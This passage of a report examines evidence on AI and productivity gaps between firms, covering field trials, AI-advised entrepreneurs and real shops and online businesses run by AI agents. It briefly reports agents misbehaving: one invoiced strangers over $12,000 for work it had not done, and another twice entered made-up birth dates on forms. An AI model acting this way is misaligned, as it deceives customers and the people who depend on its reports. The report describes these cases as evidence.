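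The existing studies also mostly cover older kinds of AI. During 2026, companies began making more use of AI agents, which can carry out a series of steps on their own instead of only answering questions. None of the firm-level studies in the table has data after March.

| Study | Latest data | AI covered |
|---|---|---|
| McElheran and colleagues | 2022 | Industrial systems such as machine vision |
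| Coyle and colleagues | 2023 | Any AI used in the firm's processes |
| Babina and colleagues | 2024 | Work by employees with AI skills |
| Barwick and colleagues | July 2025 | Tools built into shop software |
| Yu and colleagues | 2025 | AI described in annual reports |
| Yotzov and colleagues | January 2026 | Any AI, most often for writing text |
| Chatterji and colleagues | March 2026 | Mostly ChatGPT, with little use of agents |

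The amount of text ChatGPT Enterprise produced for companies grew sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026, and about half of that growth came from existing customers.

Agents could help weaker firms if they take over some of the reorganising that makes adoption costly, such as putting records in order or connecting old software. But they could help strong firms more, because a company with good data and clear targets can hand over work sooner. *Companies still don't quite know what to do with AI* (Peck, 2026) reports that in November 2026 executives were still saying that employees reported gains but their companies saw few results. Some firms, including banks, were holding back on agents because they feared hacks or liability for an agent's mistakes.

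## What happens when AI advises or runs a business?

Firms that choose AI differ from firms that don't, so surveys can't easily isolate its effect. Trials do this better, especially when researchers assign the AI at random. In narrow, well-defined jobs, AI has so far helped weaker workers most. When AI advised whole businesses, the stronger ones gained more. AI agents running real businesses can handle many individual tasks, but most of these businesses have lost money.

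### Passing on what the best workers do

AI could narrow productivity gaps by learning what the best performers do and passing it on to everyone else. The best-known evidence comes from a 2023 study of 5,179 customer support agents at a software company, by the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond. Some of the agents had a tool that suggested replies while they chatted with customers. Its developers had trained it on past conversations, using data on which agents were most successful.

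Agents with the tool solved 14 percent more problems per hour on average. Novices and less skilled agents improved by 34 percent, while the most skilled and experienced gained almost nothing. *Empowering Business Transformation* (2023) summarises an analysis of the agents' messages, which suggested that less skilled agents began to communicate more like the best ones.

The company didn't choose at random who got the tool, but it introduced the tool in stages, so the economists could compare agents who had it with those still waiting. The tool used a version of GPT-3, a far weaker model than those of 2026, so the size of the gain is out of date. The pattern also may not hold everywhere. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in customer service at the Chinese company Alibaba, found signs that AI can disrupt the work of top-performing agents, which would narrow the gap without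 raising output much.

The software company's agents learned from their colleagues, but to narrow the gap between firms, an AI would have to learn from one firm's best staff and then advise its competitors. Bakery B has little reason to share its baking records with an adviser that also works for Bakery A. An AI can still pass on what it learned from public sources, but those sources may not include what makes Bakery B unusually good.

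Gains also tend to be smaller in settings closer to ordinary work. *AI and jobs* (Del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the research and found productivity gains of 20 to 60 percent in controlled trials and 15 to 30 percent in field experiments. Observational studies generally found even smaller gains.

In one review, over 70 percent of the experiments covered simple tasks. The review rates tasks by how much knowledge and context they require, how clear the goal is and how much they depend on other tasks. Running a company is difficult in all four ways. On complex tasks, the evidence is mixed on whether stronger or weaker workers gain more from AI.

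### Advice to whole businesses

The most direct test of AI as a business adviser was a five-month experiment in Kenya. Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024), in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, randomly gave some of 640 entrepreneurs access to a GPT-4-based assistant that could answer questions about their businesses.

On average, the assistant had no detectable effect on revenue or profit. In the version published in *Management Science*, Otis and colleagues report that the effect differed with how well the business was doing at the start. Entrepreneurs whose businesses were doing badly did almost 10 percent worse with the assistant, while those whose businesses were doing well may have gained over 15 percent. If both estimates are right, the ratio of the stronger group's performance to the weaker group's grew by about 28 percent (1.15 ÷ 0.90), so the weaker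 businesses fell further behind.

The two groups asked similar questions and got similar advice, but acted on different suggestions. For example, an AI might suggest that a struggling bakery cut its prices, advertise more or bake a new kind of bread. All three can be good ideas, but a price cut could ruin a bakery that already earns almost nothing per loaf. An owner who can tell which suggestion fits probably already runs a better bakery.

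A newer model might gather more information about the business and rule out the bad options itself, so the Kenyan result is weak evidence about what AI advice can do in 2026. But it shows that cheap advice can harm the firms that need it most.

*Mapping AI into Production* (Kim, Kim and Koning, 2026), a more recent trial with 515 high-growth start-ups, found much larger effects. The researchers told some of the start-ups how other firms had reorganised their work around AI, which encouraged them to look for uses in more parts of their business. The trial therefore tested the value of knowing where to use AI, rather than the value of having access to it.

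The start-ups that got this information found 44 percent more uses for AI, mostly in product development and strategy. They completed 12 percent more tasks, were 18 percent more likely to gain paying customers and earned 1.9 times as much revenue. Their demand for labour didn't change, and they sought 39.5 percent less outside investment.

The revenue gains were largest among start-ups at or above the 90th percentile, and very few firms can produce an average of 1.9. If ten start-ups each earn $10,000 and one grows tenfold while the rest stay the same, their combined revenue rises by a factor of 1.9. Start-ups also have small revenues that can multiply quickly, and many sell software, which they can copy for almost nothing, whereas a cement works couldn't nearly double its output by finding more uses for AI.

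In both trials, better firms got more out of similar information. The trials are not fully independent, because Rembrand Koning, a Harvard economist, worked on both.

AI seems more likely to help weaker firms when it does a specific job for them. On the Chinese marketplace where small sellers gained most, AI wrote the listings, so sellers didn't have to work out how to apply general advice. *Generative AI and Firm Productivity* (2026) describes field experiments with AI in seven parts of an online retailer's business. A 2025 version reported that the effect on sales ranged from zero to 16.3 percent, with larger gains for smaller and newer sellers. The experiments held prices and inputs constant, so the extra sales count as a gain in total factor productivity (TFP).

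### Shops with an AI manager

An AI that runs the whole business doesn't depend on an owner to pick the right advice. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) put the company's model, Claude, in charge of a small shop in its San Francisco office. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, built the system and stocked the shelves.

In the first phase, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run the shop for about a month. The shop lost money, partly because employees talked the AI into selling them metal cubes far below cost. In the second phase, with newer models and better tools, the shop expanded to New York and London and had few loss-making weeks.

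One of the most useful changes was a fixed procedure that required the AI to check what a product cost and how long delivery would take before quoting a price. The AI could also now see what it had paid for each item in stock. These are basic management practices like those the consultants taught the Indian weaving firms, and they also helped an AI manager.

Adding a second AI as chief executive helped less. It cut discounts by about 80 percent, but it tripled refunds and approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic points out that both AIs used the same model and so shared many weaknesses. A firm that uses one AI to supervise another could have the same problem.

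Andon Labs later ran two experiments that served the public. One was Andon Market, a shop that opened in San Francisco in 2026 with an AI manager called Luna, based on Claude. According to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*, Luna had $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit. Luna predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely. Schäfer's *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco* reported that the shop was still losing money in September.

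The other experiment is a café in Stockholm, run by an agent called Mona that uses Google's Gemini. In *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, Landymore (2026) reports that Mona arranged electricity and internet, advertised jobs, got a permit for outdoor seating and opened accounts with wholesalers. But on some days it ordered too much bread, and on others it ordered too late, so the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. It also bought canned tomatoes that no dish used and 3,000 rubber gloves. Andon Labs thinks Mona lost track of earlier orders because it can process only a limited amount of text at once.

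In about its first month, the café had $5,700 in sales and spent over $16,000 of its $21,000 budget, including some setup costs. By November it was still unprofitable. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that the café made fewer than ten sales on most days, and that on many days running the AI cost as much as the café took in, or more.

Neither experiment has a comparison group. Many new cafés lose money under human managers, and a better bread order wouldn't help much if fewer than ten people a day buy anything. The results therefore provide little evidence about whether AI could improve an established café with regular customers.

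### Fifteen online businesses in 77 hours

The newest models did no better at starting businesses from nothing. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, published in December 2026, three leading models each invented and ran five online businesses. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each business had $1,000, a bank account, a web browser and a way to take payments. The agents could not send unsolicited sales messages and had to deliver each order within 24 hours.

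| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 |

All 15 businesses lost money, even without counting the cost of running the models. Ranking the agents by profit over three days favored the least active one, GPT-6.2 Astra, which lost the least because it spent little. It also turned away customers who wanted to pay.

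Claude Fable 5.2's five businesses lost a combined $1,013, but they might have nearly broken even with a typical sales rate. They sold to 1.7 percent of the people who clicked on their advertisements, compared with about 4 percent for a typical business run by people. At 4 percent, their revenue would have been about $1,640 instead of $698, which would have cut the loss to about $70 if the extra orders had cost nothing to fulfil. But 77 hours is too short to build a reputation or win repeat customers, which many real businesses depend on.

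An earlier trial with fewer rules went worse. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) gave seven agents $300 and a computer each and told them to make as much money as possible in 72 hours. They earned nothing. One invoiced strangers more than $12,000 for work it hadn't done, and most were idle much of the time. The agents used about $2,800 of computing and spent $360 on other purchases.

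Bottleneck Labs' previous experiment is more relevant to catch-up because it started with an existing business. In *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business*, an agent took over a simple phone app with 61 users for 24 hours. It made several useful code changes but couldn't find a way to reach new customers. The app ended the day with 66 users and no new revenue, and the experiment lost $447.

AI agents do much better in simulations. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, models run a simulated vending machine business for a year, and GPT-6 Astra finished with an average of $15,515 in the bank. The agents with real businesses had to find customers, which the simulated machine has from the start.

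### Cooling systems and delivery routes

Software can also control one part of a business and leave the rest to people. This can save money, but often on only a small share of total costs.

Google reported in 2016 that an AI system from its subsidiary DeepMind had cut the energy used to cool its data centres by 40 percent. This reduced total overhead, meaning all the energy that doesn't reach the computers, by 15 percent. At the time, Google's data centres used about 12 watts of overhead for every 100 watts of computing. A 15 percent cut therefore saves 1.8 watts out of 112, or about 1.6 percent of the electricity bill.

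In 2022 Google and DeepMind published tests of a similar system in two buildings belonging to other organisations. It saved 9 percent of the cooling energy in one and 13 percent in the other. If cooling made up a fifth of a building's energy use, the larger saving would cut its total energy use by less than 3 percent.

The parcel company UPS estimated that its route-planning software, ORION, would save $300 million to $400 million a year, or at most 0.7 percent of its 2016 revenue of about $61 billion. ORION is older optimisation software rather than a modern AI agent.

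A firm could combine many such savings, and software that works in one building can spread to thousands. But a dozen savings of 1 percent would make a firm about 12 percent more efficient, not three times as productive. McElheran and colleagues found that AI may lower productivity at first on production lines.

### Buying firms to run them with AI

If AI can make an ordinary firm much more productive, investors could profit by buying such firms and reorganising them. As owners, they would have the authority to change how the firms work, which an adviser lacks, and they would lose their own money if AI didn't help.

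In 2025 the news site TechCrunch reported that the venture capital firm General Catalyst had set aside $1.5 billion to build AI companies that would buy established service businesses. One of these AI companies, Titan, develops AI for companies that manage other firms' computer systems, and bought one such company. General Catalyst said pilot projects had shown Titan could automate 38 percent of the typical tasks at companies of this kind.

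The $1.5 billion is a plan, and the 38 percent is an investor's statement about pilots. Neither is an audited result. Automating 38 percent of tasks doesn't necessarily cut costs by 38 percent, because the tasks may be short and people may still have to check the work. Private American companies usually don't have to publish audited accounts, so outsiders may learn little about how these purchases turn out.

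Even a very profitable purchase could involve only a modest gain in productivity. Suppose a firm has revenue of $10 million and costs of $9 million. Cutting its costs by $1 million, or 11 percent, would double its profit from $1 million to $2 million, but the firm would be only about 12 percent more productive. Profits can also rise because the new owner raises prices. A fair test would compare the output and inputs of purchased firms with those of similar firms that investors didn't buy.

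Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, thinks the main threat to existing firms is new companies with no human staff that undercut them (Fortune, 2026). The losses in Andon Labs' trials suggest that such companies were not yet competitive in December 2026.

### Which management tasks has AI done?

AI agents have chosen products, set prices, found suppliers, applied for permits and advertised jobs, with uneven results. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on office tasks from the research group Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

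Andon Market has come closest to testing an AI's authority over staff. Luna interviewed and hired people, and in August 2026 it recommended dismissing an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. It had warned the employee repeatedly, but *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had lost track of the attendance policy it wrote. People at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried it out, according to *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026). Andon Labs is the legal employer and guarantees the staff's pay, according to Fortune. The staff therefore worked for a human company that took advice from an AI, so the experiment can't show whether staff would accept an AI with the final say.

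Owners also have to be willing to hand over decisions. Colaiacovo and Koning studied 199 start-up founders in 2026. According to the writer Antoine Buteau's summary of their paper, they found that delegation to AI depends on this willingness as well as on what founders think AI can do. Some caution is reasonable, given the false invoices. In the December trial, Gemini 4 Neon twice entered made-up birth dates on forms, while Claude Fable 5.2 refused to do so. Before giving an AI-run firm credit, a supplier would want to know whether its agent makes things up.

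None of these trials tested the kind of hard bargaining with a workforce that changed work rules at the iron mines and NUMMI. Luna managed only a few shop staff, whose pay was guaranteed.

Physical inspection is another gap. The AI shopkeepers relied mostly on records and messages, while people stocked the shelves and served the coffee. When an employee told Claude that people were stealing from the office shop, it had no way to check. Davidson and Hadshar propose that cameras and sensors might give an AI manager much of the information it needs in a factory. Researchers could test this by taking a group of ordinary factories, randomly assigning AI managers to some of them, and measuring output, hours and materials at all of them, as the Mumbai experiment did with human consultants.
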